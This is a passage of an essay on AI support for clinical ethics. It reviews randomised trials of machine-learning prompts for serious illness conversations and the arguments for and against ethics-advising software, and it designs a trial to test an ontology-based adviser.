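| High-risk patients | 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) | 304 of 1,999 (15.2%) | 11.6 points |

The 95% confidence interval for high-risk patients is 8.2 to 15.5 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clinicians changed their decisions about behaviour that many ethicists would consider a duty, but they still documented no conversation after about 85% of high-risk appointments.

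*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* gives later results for 20,506 patients. Conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, and systemic cancer treatment, such as chemotherapy, near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

### Separating the norm from the prompt

The clinicians in the trial already knew the norm behind the prompts. All of them had trained in holding these conversations at least three months before the trial, and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing their numbers with their colleagues'. With the training and emails alone, they documented conversations at only 3.6% of high-risk appointments. The increase must therefore have come from how the prompts applied the norm, by naming particular patients, arriving on the right morning and changing the form of the feedback.

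Manz and colleagues could not separate these parts, though they suspected that sending reminders by default had the largest effect. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, examined some of them in a second randomised trial, with 4,450 high-risk patients. Every clinician received the text reminders. Half of the clinical teams also received weekly comparisons with their peers, and half of the patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them for a conversation. This produced four groups:

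| Added to the reminders | Patients with a documented conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 11.5% |
| Questionnaire for patients | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Neither addition made a noticeable difference alone. Together they may have helped, but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for their combined benefit barely excludes no effect. The result suggests that comparison with peers was not the main reason the first trial succeeded. It cannot show how much the reminder itself contributed, because every group received one.

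The first trial also affected patients the model had not flagged. Subtracting the high-risk appointments from the totals shows that conversations with everyone else rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians had got used to thinking about a patient's risk of dying. If so, people can gradually learn from prompts to apply a norm in cases the software does not cover.

Documenting a conversation is only a step towards respecting a patient's wishes. In the second trial, the groups did not differ significantly in aggressive treatment near the end of life or in referrals to palliative care. Fewer treatments near death are an improvement only for patients who did not want the treatments, and 62.1% of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. A hospital that judged its prompts by how much chemotherapy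 they prevented could therefore violate the norm it wanted to promote.

The prompts worked without an ontology. The only ethical judgement encoded in them was the rule about whom to include, which set a cut-off of a 10% risk of dying within six months and a limit of six names. A patient with a 9% risk might also have wanted to talk. Stating the cut-off more formally in an ontology would not show that 10% was right.

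### Reasons for and against AI in clinical ethics

Prompting a doctor to ask what a patient wants is less controversial than advising on what to do when the patient cannot answer. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, collected the arguments about such advice from 44 publications. The review appeared in *BMC Medical Ethics* and sorts most of them by ethical principle:

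| Principle | For using AI | Against using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It may predict an unconscious patient's wishes better than relatives do | It reduces the patient to statistics about similar people |
| Beneficence | Small hospitals without an ethics service could use it | It may miss the context of an individual case |
| Nonmaleficence | It could relieve relatives of some of the burden of deciding | It could add to their stress if it disagrees with them, and staff may lose ethical skills |
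| Justice | It could make decisions less biased | It could repeat biases in its data or favour the hospital's budget |

Many of these arguments depend on facts that researchers could establish. For instance, they could test whether a program predicts patients' wishes better than relatives do by asking patients who can still answer for themselves. Yet only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research. Of the five tools discussed in them, only METHAD had been built.

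The argument from access seems the strongest in favour, because the current alternative in small hospitals may be no ethics service at all. It holds only if the program's advice is better than none. The objection about statistics is stronger against tools that predict a patient's choice from facts such as age or religion than against a program that applies the patient's own written instructions, which is a more natural task for an ontology.

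An ontology would help with some of the other objections, because staff could check whether any of its rules favoured the budget. But the publications say little about transparency, which Benzinger and colleagues consider a neglected part of the debate, along with justice and how people interact with the software. The worry about losing ethical skills would remain even if the program's reasoning were clear. The unprompted conversations in the Pennsylvania trial are somewhat encouraging, though a reminder to talk to a patient leaves more of the thinking to the doctor than an ethical verdict does.

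### A trial that would isolate the ontology

A trial of an ontology-based adviser against no adviser would not be enough, because any benefit could come from the reminder alone. The trial needs a norm that staff already accept and several ways of presenting it. Suppose a hospital wants to prevent doctors from giving patients treatments they have refused in writing. All the doctors receive the same training, and the researchers randomly assign clinical teams to four groups:

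| Group | What the doctor sees when ordering a treatment |
|---|---|
| No prompt | Nothing |
| General prompt | A reminder to check the patient's wishes |
| Ordinary program | A warning that names the refusal |
| Ontology | A warning in the same words, from an ontology-based program |

The general prompt appears in the same cases as the ordinary program's warning. Comparing the general prompt with no prompt measures the effect of a well-timed reminder, and comparing it with the ordinary program's warning measures the added effect of naming the refusal. The difference between the last two groups is the ontology's contribution to the decision. Assigning whole teams to groups is safer than assigning individual patients, because doctors may apply what they learn from one patient's warning to the next patient.

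The two programs can affect decisions differently only when one issues a warning and the other does not. For example, a patient may have refused dialysis before a doctor orders haemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis. The ontology contains this relationship, so its reasoner finds the conflict. The ordinary program misses it if its list contains only the word "dialysis". A longer list might catch the same case, so both development teams should have the same policy, patient data and working hours to keep the comparison fair.

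Researchers should therefore run both programs silently in every group, as Manz and colleagues ran their risk model before the prompts began, and record each disagreement. Let d be the share of relevant orders on which the programs disagree, and e the change in decisions that a warning causes in those cases. If the disagreements all go the same way, the difference over all orders is:

```
overall difference = d × e
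```

If the programs disagree on 4% of orders and a warning changes 20% of those decisions, the overall difference is 0.8 percentage points. A rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group is 16p(1 − p)/δ², where p is the rate of the decision being studied and δ is the difference to be detected. With p near 50%, detecting a difference of 0.8 points takes about 62,500 orders per group. Among the disagreements alone, the difference is 20 points, and detecting it takes about 100 disagreements per group, which would occur in roughly 2,500 orders. The real numbers would be higher, because doctors on the same team tend to act alike.

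The ordinary program can also issue a warning when the other does not. A panel of clinicians and ethicists should judge each disputed order without knowing which program flagged it. Otherwise, a program that led doctors to withhold treatment from patients who wanted it would appear to succeed. For the same reason, the main outcomes should be how many patients received treatment they had refused and how many missed treatment they wanted, rather than how often doctors followed warnings.

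The researchers would need to test explanations separately, because a warning that cites the patient's own document might be more persuasive regardless of which program produced it. They could show the source to half of the teams in each of the last two groups, much as Takvorian and colleagues combined their two additions.

Halfway through the study, the hospital could change its policy, for instance by requiring doctors to confirm any refusal more than a year old. Both development teams would update their programs, and the researchers would record the hours this took and the mistakes it introduced. If the ontology took two days to update and the ordinary program took two weeks, the hospital would have a good reason to prefer the ontology, even if both programs led doctors to the same decisions.
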